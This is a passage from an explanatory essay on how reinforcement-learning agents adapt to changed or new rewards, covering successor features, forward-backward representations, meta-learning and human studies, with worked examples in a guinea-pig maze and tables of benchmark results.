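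Alegre and colleagues also compared their method with one that always trains next on the weights for which the stored policies do worst. In a version of the four rooms, that method led for the first five training runs but then stopped improving, while theirs continued to improve. Alver and Precup's method did poorly there, probably because the test used discounted returns. In a test with a robot arm and neural networks, Alegre and colleagues' method solved the problem after five training runs, and the other methods still hadn't quite matched it after fifteen.

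The last experiment comes close to the cleaner test needed after the Minecart results. After 15 training runs with the robot arm, the researchers changed the weights every 10,000 steps and measured the agent's returns when it combined its stored policies without learning new ones. Its returns were always similar to or higher than those of the other methods, while a DQN agent that had to keep relearning its values struggled. This supports the claim that an agent with values for each objective can adapt almost at once. But the stored policies had taken 3 million steps to train, and the agent could observe the features throughout. The guarantee of optimal behaviour also assumes accurate values, which neural networks only approximate.

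### Features learned without a reward

An agent may also learn its features before it is given a task. *Disentangled Cumulants Help Successor Representations Transfer to New Tasks* (Grimm, Higgins and colleagues, 2019) proposes a method in which the agent first explores and learns a few features that describe independent aspects of the world, such as an object's position and colour. It then divides each feature into ranges and learns one policy for bringing the feature into each range. When it is given a task, it estimates the weights by regression and combines the policies with GPI.

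With k features and m ranges for each, the agent learns km policies. Grimm and colleagues prove that these can achieve at least (m + 1)^k goals, where the 1 is added because a goal can ignore a feature. For example, if the features are an object's horizontal position, vertical position and colour, each with five ranges, the agent would need 15 policies to cover 216 goals, such as "red and at the top, anywhere from left to right". The proof assumes that the agent can control each feature without disturbing the others. It also excludes tasks in which the order of actions matters, so the method could handle tidying toys into a box but not cooking a meal.

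Satinder Singh worked on this method, David Silver co-wrote both transfer papers with Barreto, and Precup worked with Alver. Three of the four researchers who wrote *Reward is enough*, the paper Vamplew and colleagues were answering, have therefore helped to develop agents that adapt by splitting a reward into parts.

The most general choice is to give every state its own feature. The successor features then record how often a policy will visit each state, with later visits discounted, and any reward that depends only on the state is a weighted sum of the features. Alegre and colleagues show that their algorithm could in principle find a best policy for every such reward. But the number of weight vectors it has to check can grow exponentially with the number of features, so the algorithm is impractical in an environment with many states. Forward-backward representations instead learn a compressed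 description of a policy's discounted future visits.

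## Can an agent prepare for rewards it has never seen?

Successor features help only if they cover what people will later care about, and the features recorded in the guinea pigs' maze did not include pesticide. An agent can avoid this problem by learning which places each of its policies leads to. When someone later scores those places, the agent can work out which policy scores best. Its training needs no task reward. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning because the agent gets no practice at the new task. They often call the trained system a behavioural foundation model, which *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes as a policy that is trained on a large data set of varied behaviour and can take on new tasks without additional training.

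### Recording where a policy leads

The successor measure of a policy is the discounted amount of time the agent will spend in each state. If the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy, the measure for another state x is

M(s, a, x) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in x after t steps)

In the maze with a fork, suppose a policy turns left and then chooses location 4. That choice comes one step after the turn, so with γ = 0.9 the measure is 0.9 for location 4 and 0 for the other stashes. Once someone supplies a reward r(x) for each state, the policy's action value is

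Q(s, a) = Σ M(s, a, x) r(x)

*A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy's successor measure is therefore enough to calculate the policy's action value for any reward. This calculation is the same as using successor features with one feature for every state.

The full measure is far too large to store in most environments. With a million states there are a trillion pairs of states, and every policy has its own measure. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, proposed compressing it into two functions, each of which outputs a list of d numbers:

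M(s, a, x) ≈ **F**(s, a, **z**) · **B**(x) × ρ(x)

The forward representation **F** summarises where the agent is heading, and the backward representation **B** summarises how an agent can reach x. The factor ρ(x) is the share of the training data that comes from x. The task code **z**, another list of d numbers, selects the policy. In each state s, the agent takes the action a with the highest **F**(s, a, **z**) · **z**.

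When a reward arrives, the agent calculates its code by averaging over the states in its data:

**z** = E[ **B**(x) r(x) ]

This code selects an optimal policy for the reward. Multiplying the policy's successor measure by the reward and summing over states gives its action value, **F**(s, a, **z**) · E[ **B**(x) r(x) ]. Because **z** = E[ **B**(x) r(x) ], this equals **F**(s, a, **z**) · **z**, which is the quantity the policy maximises. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own action values in every state, which makes it optimal.

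Touati and Ollivier's theorem guarantees this for every bounded reward if the dynamics stay the same, the factorisation is exact for every code, and the agent always takes the maximising action. If **F** · **B** is wrong by ε on average, the policy loses at most 3ε / (1 − γ) times the largest reward.

### Training without a task reward

The training program picks a recorded step from s to s′, a random code **z** and an unrelated state x from the data. It moves its estimate of the time the agent will spend in x after s towards γ times the estimate after s′, and adds a correction for the agent's current state. This resembles Q-learning with a reward for being in x. Every step leads to some state, so the program can learn from every step, even if the agent never reaches anything a user would value.

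*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) calls this training "pseudo reward-free" because each random code stands for a made-up reward. The agent practises on many invented tasks, but it learns nothing about which tasks people will ask for.

### From a new reward to a policy

Suppose a vet tests the four stashes for pesticide and scores their safety at 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9. The agent has already explored the maze without reward and visited each stash equally often. To keep the arithmetic short, the example counts only visits to stashes and gives each stash a **B** with four entries, 1 for that stash and 0 for the others.

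Each stash makes up a quarter of the data, so the code is a quarter of the scores:

**z** = [0.025, 0.075, 0.05, 0.225]

If the agent turns left at the fork and then follows the policy for this code, it will go to location 4, so the forward representation is 0.9 ÷ 0.25 = 3.6 in the fourth entry and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by the code gives 0.81. If it turns right, it will go to location 2, which gives 3.6 × 0.075 = 0.27. The agent therefore turns left. In the passage, location 4 is worth 0.9 and location 1 is worth 0.1, so the agent goes to location 4. It would not have headed there from the start under any weighting of hay and carrot.

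### What this does to the original claim

The agent in this example received no reward during training, yet it went straight to the best stash because it knew where its policies led. An agent trained on one scalar reward could learn the same thing from the states it passes through. That knowledge would give it a basis for adapting, which Vamplew and colleagues argued it lacks.

The proof about Chester and Louis still holds because it concerns an agent that receives only the new weights. The agent in the pesticide example needs a score for each stash, whereas an agent that has learned from a vector reward needs only the two weights. Learning from a vector reward therefore reduces the information someone has to supply after a change, but it isn't necessary if that person can score states directly.

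Getting those scores can take time. If the user can write the reward as a formula, the agent can apply it to its stored data at once. If the reward comes only as a signal from the environment, Touati and Ollivier's agent has to explore again for a while to collect labelled states before it can adapt, though it doesn't need to learn a new policy during this period.

### How well do these agents perform?

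Touati and Ollivier compared their method with versions of DQN trained specifically to reach goals. The tests included a simulated robot arm and Ms. Pacman, in which the agent had to reach positions on the screen while avoiding monsters. With enough entries in the code, the forward-backward agent matched the goal-trained agents. It learned faster than they did in Ms. Pacman, where DQN failed completely without hindsight relabelling. The results come from three random seeds.

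The agent could also combine goals after training. Adding the codes of two places sent it to the nearer one, and subtracting the codes of forbidden places made it go around them. The researchers showed example routes for these tasks but didn't measure success rates. Rewards for reaching a place are also fairly simple, so matching DQN on them doesn't show that the method can match a specialist on every task.

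Later tests use fixed data sets and robots that are harder to control. In *Sparse-TD-JEPA* (2026), for example, agents train on 3 million steps of exploratory data in each of four simulated domains. The researchers measure the average return over 10 runs of each new task.

In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) found that earlier papers had reported inconsistent results on the same benchmarks, so they implemented seven methods themselves. One of these, one-step FB, is a simplified version of the forward-backward method. The table shows some of their results, averaged over eight random seeds. Higher is better, but the first three rows use a different scale from the last three.

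| Domain | Original FB | One-step FB | Best of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 619 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 187 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 546 |
| Four-legged robot in a large maze | 25 | 30 | 34 |
| Robot arm moving a cube | 2 | 3 | 30 |
| Robot arm in a scene with several objects | 6 | 8 | 19 |

One-step FB beat the original in eight of the ten domains the researchers tested. They report the average improvement as 24% in one place and as a factor of 1.4 in another, and averaging the ten ratios in their full table gives 1.4. But both versions did very badly at moving a cube, where a method that learns travel distances between states scored 30.

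All seven methods are zero-shot, so these scores don't show how much an agent loses by not training on the test reward. Indirect evidence suggests that it does lose something. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models* (Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier method that improved on zero-shot performance by 10–40% by fine-tuning the task code for the new reward. The formula for **z** evidently doesn't always find the best policy the agent has already learned. An agent that trained on the test reward from the start might do better still.

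### Humanoid robots

Researchers have also trained behavioural foundation models to control humanoid bodies. According to *A Survey of Behavior Foundation Model* (2025), one called Motivo can copy movements, reach requested poses and maximise combinations of rewards without further training. Motivo adds a discriminator network to the forward-backward method to keep the simulated body's movements close to recorded human motion. This makes the movements more natural but also builds in an assumption about which behaviours users will want.

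*BFM-Zero* (2025) trained a forward-backward model in simulation and transferred it to real humanoid robots. A user can specify a task as a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to follow, and the model turns each of these into a code for the same policy. This is good evidence that the approach can work outside a simulator. However, *BFM-Zero* also added a search for better codes for tasks that the zero-shot calculation doesn't handle well.

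### Rewards that the features can't express

In the worked example, **B** had one entry for each stash. In a large environment, **B** must be compressed, so it can't represent every reward. If **B** records only the hay and carrot at each stash, the agent can represent a reward only as a weighted sum of the two. The best fit to the vet's scores is then about 0.33 × hay + 0.37 × carrot.

| Location | Vet's score | Score the agent can represent |
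|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.38 |

The agent goes to location 3 and gets 0.2, although it received the correct score for every stash and location 4 would have given it 0.9. This is an example of a general limit that Jajoo and colleagues describe. These methods produce near-optimal policies only for rewards in the span of their features, meaning weighted sums of those features. Encoding the reward loses information, much as reducing a reward vector to one number does. The agent can't distinguish between rewards with the same code, and it treats any reward uncorrelated with **B** as zero.

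Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach prove that an exact factorisation needs a code with at least as many entries as there are pairs of states and actions, which is infinitely many when states are continuous. With any shorter code, the predicted values for some rewards can be wrong by any amount. Touati and Ollivier's bound still holds because it depends on the error ε, but more training can't always make ε small.

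The effect of using a short code depends on the reward. Touati and Ollivier found that a code with about 100 entries was enough to navigate in Ms. Pacman. In a simple maze with a reward at only one spot, an agent with 25 entries often stopped right next to its goal. They expect short codes to capture broad patterns of reward and blur local details. Losing those details may matter little for crossing a room but a lot for grasping a small object.

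Choosing features also means trading one kind of error for another. Successor features can fail to express the reward, while forward-backward representations can fail to reproduce the successor measure. Di Ventura and colleagues tested several methods in a maze with 104 states, small enough to calculate the errors exactly. Every method had some error, and the totals were comparable.

### Training that doesn't settle

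Training may not find the right functions even when the code is long enough. **F** determines the policies, and the policies determine what **F** should predict, so the target for **F** keeps changing as it is trained. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach show that the usual proof of convergence doesn't apply. They also trained the original method on an environment with only three states and three actions, and substantial errors remained after 100,000 updates. It is still not known whether training converges in general.

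Their one-step version avoids this circularity by learning only where the policy that collected the data leads. It then chooses the actions that look best if the agent follows that policy afterward. In the three-state environment, its errors in predicting that policy fell to almost zero, but those errors don't measure how well it predicts the best policy.

This simplification can make the agent miss the best reward in the maze. Suppose the exploring agent chose at random in each passage. If location 1 now scores 1, location 4 scores 0 and the two stashes on the right score 0.6 each, turning left is worth 0.5 on average and turning right is worth 0.6, before discounting. The one-step agent turns right and never reaches location 1. To reach it, the agent would have to account for its ability to choose better in the left passage than the exploring agent did.

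### What the data must contain

An agent can't learn where an action leads if nobody has tried it. The forward-backward method can make this worse because it picks the actions with the highest predicted values, and those actions may not be in the data. In a maze where a simple moving point could earn a return of at most 1,000, Jeen found that the method's predicted values rose as the data sets got smaller and poorer, even though the agents' actual returns were low.

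In another maze experiment, Jeen removed every leftward action from the data and tested whether the agent could reach two different goals. The original method overvalued the missing actions and reached neither goal. A "conservative" version, which lowers the predicted values of actions outside the data, reached both, so the remaining data contained enough information. The advantage of the conservative versions also grew as the data sets shrank.

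*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer sign of error in a simulated walking robot. Many of the learned values of the successor measure were negative, which is impossible because a successor measure is an amount of time. Making the networks larger didn't help, but changing their architecture did. The researchers also restricted learning to actions in the data, and their method produced more plausible values.

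Jajoo and colleagues suggest a simpler way to learn features: predicting the next state in compressed form. Used alone, this made the features of different states increasingly similar during training, so they could express fewer rewards. Adding a penalty for similarity prevented this. The resulting agents matched or beat more complicated methods, and succeeded with some narrow data sets on which those methods did poorly.

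### Choosing features for likely tasks

Since a short code can't serve every reward equally well, designers have to decide which rewards matter most. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) argues that they should make this choice explicit and optimise for it. Researchers judge an agent by its average performance on a set of test tasks but usually train it on a different objective, such as predicting the successor measure. Ollivier proposes assigning probabilities to possible rewards and choosing the features that give the highest expected performance.

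Under this approach, the best policy for a code is the optimal policy for the average of all rewards that share it. In the maze, the vet's scores share the hay-and-carrot code with many other possible scores. The designer should give pesticide its own entry if users often ask about it, but another feature may be a better use of the space if they almost never do.

Existing methods already make such assumptions. Ollivier shows that the usual way of fitting a reward to successor features is best if rewards in different states are independent random numbers. This is an odd model of human preferences, since nearby states often have similar value. Ollivier's alternatives include rewards that vary smoothly over time, single goals and scattered sets of goals, and he recommends mixing them when the designer doesn't know what to expect. Some of these assumptions can produce surprisingly narrow features,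 so the designer still needs to choose the assumptions well.

If designers know that the reward will depend only on the agent's position, they can use Touati and Ollivier's method to train **B** on position alone, while **F** still uses the whole state. Touati and Ollivier did this in Ms. Pacman. The agent could then represent any reward that depended only on position, including ones that weren't weighted sums of the coordinates, but not a reward for eating dots.

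### Goals that aren't sums of rewards

All these methods assume that the user's aim is a sum of rewards for individual states. The vet's aim was different, because the vet averaged how much Louis got of each food and judged him by the lower average. If location 3 is empty, the best single stash is location 4, where the smaller amount is 0.4. An animal that goes to location 4 on ten runs in thirteen and to location 2 on the other three averages about 0.54 of each food. To reach this average, the policy has to choose between the stashes at random or alternate between them.

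The original forward-backward method may never produce such a policy, because each of its codes selects the action with the highest value. Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues (2026) give an even simpler example in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*. In an environment with one state and two actions, an agent needs a random policy to use both actions equally often. They use such cases to dispute the suggestion that ordinary rewards are enough to specify any behaviour of interest, which they trace to Silver and his co-authors.

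The method adds a bonus for randomness to the action values. The code's direction still represents a reward, while its length controls how random the policy is. A code of zero gives completely random actions, and a code close to the maximum length gives a nearly fixed choice in every state.

When the aim isn't a sum of rewards, no simple formula gives the code, so the agent has to search for one. It tries many codes, uses its learned representations to estimate where each code's policy would spend its time, scores the results with the new utility function and keeps the best. Bagatella and colleagues prove that, if the representations are exact, some code's policy comes as close as desired to the best policy for any differentiable utility. The vet's rule isn't differentiable where the two amounts are equal, so it would have to be smoothed slightly for this result to apply.

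The proof shows that a good code exists but doesn't guarantee that the search will find it. Di Ventura and colleagues also ask how much searching an agent can do before its adaptation stops being zero-shot. Still, the method lets an agent adapt to some changes in the form of the utility function, as well as in its weights, without training a new policy.

### How much experience does preparation take?

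An agent that must be ready for any reward needs an accurate model of its whole environment. If it knows the list of possible objectives, it may need to learn less. In *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, Wang (2026) calculates the difference for environments with S states and A actions. The agent can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. Wang counts the queries it needs to find, for every weighting of the objectives, a policy within ε of the best one from any starting state.

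The table gives the main term of each bound, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. H is 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter, and m is the number of known objectives. Every reward lies between 0 and 1.

| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Simulator requests |
|---|---|
| One known reward | SAH³/ε² |
| Every weighting of m known objectives, earlier bound | m × SAH³/ε² |
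| Every weighting of m known objectives, Wang's bound | min(S, log(em)) × SAH³/ε² |
| Any reward at all | S × SAH³/ε² |

The four bounds share most of their terms. In each, the agent has to sample all SA combinations of state and action. Halving the permitted error ε requires four times as many requests, and doubling the horizon H requires eight times as many. Only the factor in front depends on how many rewards the agent must prepare for.

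For one objective, log(em) equals 1, so Wang's bound reduces to the ordinary bound for learning a single task. For the seventeen objectives in the tank-purchasing analysis, the factor is about 3.8, compared with 17 under the earlier bound. Preparing for any reward in an environment with 10,000 states has a factor of 10,000. These factors leave out the hidden constants, so they show how the number of requests grows rather than how many a real system would make.

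The number of samples needed rises so slowly with the number of objectives because one set of observations can serve all of them. An observation of where an action leads is as useful for hay as for carrot, and similar weightings have similar best values. Wang's agent tries every action in every state equally often, and the list of objectives affects only how many times it tries each one.

Wang also proves a lower bound that matches the new upper bound up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better in the worst case. The lower bound applies when the permitted error is small, and particular environments may be easier. The amount of data needed depends on the term min(S, log(em)), so it stops growing once the list of objectives is so long that preparing for every possible reward takes no more data.

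Reward-free exploration is harder because the agent has to travel to a state instead of jumping straight to it. Wang lists an early method that needed about S²AH⁵/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward, and later ones that reduced this to S²AH³/ε², where H is now the length of an episode. These figures also contain the factor S², but they count episodes of many steps each, so they aren't directly comparable with the numbers of simulator requests.

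These results support a more precise argument for vector rewards than the original claim. An agent can prepare without them, but in a large environment a known list of objectives can greatly reduce the experience it needs in the worst case. Wang counts only that experience, not the computation the agent needs to plan a policy from its data once the weights arrive.

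## Can an agent trained on scalar rewards adapt by other means?

Forward-backward agents can prepare for new rewards because they train without a reward. Most agents train on the reward for a particular task, but some of these can also adapt, even if they receive only one number per step. It helps if the agent has learned how its environment works, receives the new reward weights as an input, or has trained on enough rewards to recognise a new one.

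### Planning with a learned model

As an agent moves through a maze, it sees where each turn leads and how much reward it gets. It can use these observations to build a model of the dynamics, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. A model-based agent uses this model to calculate action values from scratch, while a model-free agent, such as a Q-learning agent, stores the values. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues note in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (2017) that storing values makes choices more efficient but less flexible.

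Suppose an agent trained for Chester has a correct model of the maze with a fork. Someone tells it the four stashes' values to Milo, which are 0, 1, 0.6 and 0.4. The agent works backwards from the stashes. The best option in the left passage is location 4, worth 0.4, and the best in the right passage is location 2, worth 1. With γ = 0.9, turning left is worth 0.36 and turning right is worth 0.9. The agent therefore goes straight to location 2 on its first run for Milo, although its old reward contained no information about carrot.

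If the agent had received only Milo's weights, [0, 1], it could have reached every stash but could not have identified which ones held carrot. The exception is an agent whose model also predicts what it will see at each stash. Training a model to predict images favors representing a visible carrot, whether or not carrot affects the reward. The agent could then look for carrot in its predictions, if it could tell which part of the image the second weight referred to.

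If nobody describes the new reward, the agent has to learn it from the number it receives at the end of each run. It remembers the latest reward from every stash and plans with those. For Milo, it first goes to location 1, where it expects 1 and gets 0. Next it tries location 4, where it expects 0.7 and gets 0.4. At location 3 it expects 0.6 and gets 0.6, so it keeps returning. The Q-learning agent described earlier got stuck at the same location, but reached it on its tenth run, while this agent reaches it on its third. The agent can't learn from its model of the dynamics that location 2 has become valuable.

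Planning with a model saves more time when the route to the reward is long. If a new reward appears at the end of a ten-step corridor, a basic Q-learning agent has to walk the corridor about ten times before its estimate at the entrance changes, because each trip updates the estimates only one step further back. An agent that plans with a model has to find the reward only once before it can update that estimate.

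Planning also takes computation when the reward changes. Each sweep of value iteration multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.9, it can take 44 sweeps through every state and action to cut the error to 1% of its initial size, and with γ = 0.99 it can take 459. An agent with a convex coverage set has done this work in advance and only has to compare a few stored vectors.

The model must also be accurate in places the agent had little reason to visit under the old reward. If the agent has spent nearly all its runs at location 1, it may know little about the right passage, where Milo's best stash is. Still, a model can be more useful than old policies, as it was for the ordinary agent in Mehta and colleagues' strategy game.

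A planning agent has observed its environment's dynamics as well as its reward, so it has some basis for adapting if someone gives it the new reward for each state. Vamplew and colleagues' claim that it has none is too strong in that case, but it is more plausible if the agent receives only new weights, or only new rewards as it acts.

### Treating the weights as part of the state

Since Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar-reward agent can generalise across variations in state, a defender of scalar rewards can make the weights part of the state. The enlarged state is the pair (s, **w**), and the reward is

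R((s, **w**), a) = **w** · **r**(s, a)

This function stays the same when the weights change. If the agent stops serving Chester and starts serving Milo, it has simply moved to a different part of the enlarged state space. The equation for its action values is

Q((s, **w**), a) = E[ **w** · **r** + γ max Q((s′, **w**), a′) ]

For any fixed **w**, this is the equation that Barrett and Narayanan use for a single weighting. An ordinary agent that solved the enlarged problem would therefore have the best policy for every weighting, even though it received only one number per step. If the weights changed predictably during a run, the agent could also learn to prepare for the change.

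An agent that can neither observe the weights nor infer them has to treat all its users alike. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that such an agent learns an average policy, which generally isn't the best one for any specific task. Suppose Chester and Milo use the maze equally often and the agent doesn't know which of them it is serving. The average rewards at the four stashes are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.55, so it sends both animals to location 3. Each gets 0.6, although Chester could get 1 at location 1 and Milo could get 1 at location 2. If the agent receives the weights as an input, it can learn to send each animal to its favourite stash.

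An agent that has served only Chester and Milo has to guess what to do for Louis. A table would have no entry for his weights, but a network can estimate the missing values from those it has learned. For the reward at a single stash, linear interpolation between the known values is exact. Location 4 gives Chester 0.7 and Milo 0.4, and Louis's reward there is 0.55, halfway between them.

The same method fails for the value of the best behaviour. Chester and Milo can each get 1 from their best stash, so a straight line predicts 1 for Louis, but he can get only 0.6. The straight-line guess is never too low, because the curve of best values can only bend upwards, but it can be much too high. To correct the guess, the agent needs practice with weights between the two extremes.

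If the weights never vary in training, including them in the state doesn't help. An agent that has always seen [1, 0] has no evidence about what the second number means, so the proof about Chester and Louis still applies. Varying the weights over too narrow a range can also fail. If every animal in training had a hay weight above 0.6, location 1 would always have been the best choice, and the agent could have performed perfectly while ignoring the weights.

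A reward vector makes this practice more efficient, because one visit to a stash shows what it is worth to any animal, while a scalar reward received for Chester applies only to Chester. An agent with the vector can therefore act for its current user while learning policies for others, which Vamplew and colleagues call multi-policy learning. They write that an agent observing only a scalar cannot "readily" do this. That claim is easier to defend than "no basis", because an agent that knows the weights can eventually get the same information by visiting each stash under enough different weightings.

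It is uncertain how much the vector helps in practice. The UVFA in Abels and colleagues' Minecart test also had access to the reward vector, and Huang and colleagues' humanoid tests gave mixed results for single and separate critics. Neither result shows that a scalar-reward agent must do badly when its training covers the relevant weights.

The enlarged state can also handle some changes in the form of the utility function. If the vet might start judging each meal by whichever food Louis gets less of, the designer can add an input for which rule applies. If the rule depended on everything Louis eats during a longer run, the state would also have to include how much hay and carrot he has eaten so far. The designer would then have to measure the two foods separately, so the agent would receive the components as part of its state instead of its reward.

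### Learning to recognise the reward

An agent that isn't given the weights has to infer them from its rewards. Meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to do this by giving it a large set of tasks and several attempts at each. The agent keeps a record of the states, actions and rewards from its earlier attempts at the current task, often in the memory of a neural network. Because the agent is trained to maximize its total reward over all the attempts, it may learn to give up some reward early to find out what the task is.

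Methods differ in how they teach the agent to identify a task. Some train it to predict known task settings, such as the weights. Others train it to predict the dynamics, or rely on reward, because an agent that recognises its task will earn more. Some researchers also let the agent make a few attempts before they start counting its score.

To see what such an agent might learn in the maze, suppose it serves a new animal every six runs, and each animal's hay weight h is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent never sees h, only the animal's satisfaction after each meal.

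| First stop | Average reward | What the reward reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Location 1 | 0.5 | h, because the reward is h |
| Location 2 | 0.5 | h, because the reward is 1 − h |
| Location 3 | 0.6 | nothing, because the reward is always 0.6 |
| Location 4 | 0.55 | h, because the reward is 0.4 + 0.3h |

Once the agent knows h, it can choose the best stash and earn an average of 0.76 per run. Starting at location 4 therefore earns an average of 0.55 + 5 × 0.76 = 4.35 over six runs, while always going to location 3 earns 3.6. Location 4 is the best first stop, although it is never the best stash for an animal with known tastes. If the rewards were noisy, location 1 might be a better first stop because its reward depends more strongly on h.

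Training for the highest total reward favours this strategy, so nobody has to program it. But the strategy depends on the tasks used in training. Suppose the vet's pesticide scores (0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9) become the new reward. The agent goes to location 4 and receives 0.9. In training, location 4 never gave more than 0.7, and the highest rewards there came from animals that liked only hay. The agent might respond as if it were serving another hay lover and move to location 1, where the reward is 0.1.

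### The ColorGrid comparison

Grigsby and colleagues compared meta-learning with behavioural foundation models in a simple test called ColorGrid. The agent moves around a grid, which was 9 by 9 in the main comparison, and its reward depends on which cell it is in. It aims to find the cell with the highest reward and stay there.

The researchers could give the cells new rewards, which changed only what the agent should value. They could also shuffle the cells, which changed the dynamics because any cell could then be next to any other. The 81 cells can be arranged in 81! (about 6 × 10¹²⁰) ways, too many for an agent to learn individually.

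Both kinds of agent trained on large data sets of random movement and then had six episodes to adapt to each test task. Only the meta-learning agent received rewards during training. The researchers reported the better of two versions of the foundation model, one of which was the forward-backward method. The foundation model used OptiBFM, a recent method that revises the estimate of the task code as the agent collects rewards, rather than relying on a prepared set of states labelled with the new reward.

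When the arrangement of cells stayed the same, the foundation model adapted to new rewards without having trained on any. The meta-learning agent had to train on many rewards before it could generalise to unfamiliar ones. However, the foundation model took nearly all six episodes to reach its best performance. Meta-learning biases an agent's guesses towards the kinds of reward it has already encountered, which should help it recognise familiar tasks sooner but can mislead it on new ones.

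The ranking changed when the training data covered several arrangements. The foundation model's performance collapsed, while the meta-learning agent kept benefiting from more variety. The meta-learning agent needed a wide range of both arrangements and rewards to do as well on new tasks as on training tasks.

The size of the gap between the two methods means little. Meta-learning usually works best when the agent collects its own data during training, and Grigsby and colleagues acknowledge that using fixed data put it at a slight disadvantage. ColorGrid is also a deliberately simple problem. The more useful result is how each method's performance changed as the training tasks became more varied.

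The foundation model failed because it could not infer which arrangement it was in. Grigsby and colleagues added a network that estimates the arrangement from recent steps. The network learns by predicting a compressed form of the next state and the action the agent took between two states. With it, the foundation model could adapt across arrangements again.

The effect was smaller in a simulated humanoid robot that had to copy recorded movements. A foundation model trained without changes in wind or gravity had an average joint-position error of 117.2 under familiar conditions. Training with varied wind and gravity raised the error to 132.7, and adding the network that estimates the conditions reduced it to 121.5.

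Grigsby and colleagues also combined the two approaches in a system called MetaBFM. They report that it can match ordinary meta-learning on the kinds of task used in training and generalise to rewards outside the training set.

An agent that receives one number per step can adapt to a new reward within a few attempts, but only after training on many other rewards. Vamplew and colleagues were describing an agent that has observed only its current reward, so a meta-learning agent isn't a direct counterexample to their claim. It does show that the difficulty comes as much from training on a single task as from receiving a single number.

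### Would a rich environment be enough?

In meta-learning, designers choose a range of tasks so that the agent will learn to adapt. *Reward is enough* suggests that such preparation may be unnecessary. Silver and his co-authors argue that a sufficiently rich environment would keep presenting unfamiliar situations, and that a good enough agent would learn to generalise because it would need to do so to keep earning reward.

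One of their examples is a squirrel whose reward might be the length of its life. Finding food matters more to its survival when it is hungry, and avoiding injury matters more when it is in danger. To live as long as possible, the squirrel has to keep changing its priorities, although its reward function never changes. The squirrel can detect hunger and danger, so this works for the same reason as adding the weights to the state.

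Vamplew and colleagues reply that animals don't pursue a single objective. Evolution selects for reproduction, but animals have separate drives for needs such as food, water and social contact. Even the drive for salt involves several signals, including taste, sensations from digestion and the concentration of the blood. They also argue that pain and hunger couldn't share one reward signal, because pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours or days.

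The argument about timing is weaker than the rest of the reply. A scalar reward can depend on the state, so it could include a large immediate penalty for injury and a penalty for hunger that starts small and grows over time. Combining the penalties would make it harder to change their relative importance later, but it wouldn't prevent the animal from treating pain as more urgent.

Evolution gives some support to both sides. Selection for one objective eventually produced animals that can balance many objectives, so such abilities can emerge. But evolution did this by changing the design of animals over many generations, whereas Silver and his colleagues are discussing what an agent learns through its own experience. Vamplew and colleagues consider it more practical to build several rewards into an artificial agent from the start than to wait for such abilities to emerge.

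This reply is plausible because meta-learning takes a lot of work to set up. According to Grigsby and colleagues, most meta-learning research uses small problems for which it is easy to generate many similar tasks. They cite a system called AdA as a rare large-scale exception, for which a team of developers adapted a commercial game engine to produce complex tasks. They expect new simulators and AI tools to make varied environments much easier to produce, but still consider it difficult to create a set of rewards that covers everything people might want. If designers already know that users care about hay and carrot, recording the amount of each is far simpler.

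The two sides disagree less about language. Vamplew and colleagues agree that agents maximising a scalar reward can learn to communicate and even develop languages with complex structure. They doubt that such agents would learn to use language in all the ways humans do, such as persuading someone without damaging a long-term relationship. They think an agent with several objectives is far more likely to acquire these abilities, but they don't rule out that a scalar-reward agent could.

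A rich environment also prepares an agent only for the kinds of change that occur in it. The squirrel can learn to respond to hunger because hunger repeatedly affects its chances of survival. If a keeper began rewarding it for something that had never affected its survival, its experience with changing priorities might be little help.

### How people respond to new weights

Psychologists have also compared these algorithms with the choices people make when their goals change in a familiar environment. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) gave participants a task with two successive decisions, several features and changing reward functions, then tested which algorithm best matched their choices. The candidates included planning with a model, ordinary model-free learning, a UVFA, which estimates values across tasks, and successor features with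 GPI, which evaluates old policies under the new reward.

A large preregistered experiment followed three exploratory ones. Participants who learned the task tended to reuse earlier policies, as successor features with GPI would predict. A minority behaved more like a UVFA.

Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, used a simpler game while scanning the brains of 38 participants. Players chose one of four cities, each with different amounts of three kinds of gem. Before each choice, they saw the current price of each kind, which could be negative. Their profit was the sum of each kind's price times its count in the chosen city, so the prices were the weights and the gem counts were the features.

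The table shows the profit from each city. The order of the gems and the names of the cities changed between rounds, but the structure stayed the same.

| Prices of the three gems | City A | City B | City C | City D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: [1, −1, 0] | 70 | −140 | 10 | −10 |
| Training: [−1, 1, 0] | −70 | 140 | −10 | 10 |
| Training: [1, −2, 0] | 20 | −340 | −70 | −160 |
| Training: [−2, 1, 0] | −190 | 80 | −100 | −130 |
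| Test: [2, −1, −1] | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| Test: [−1, 1, 1] | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| Test: [1, −1, 1] | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
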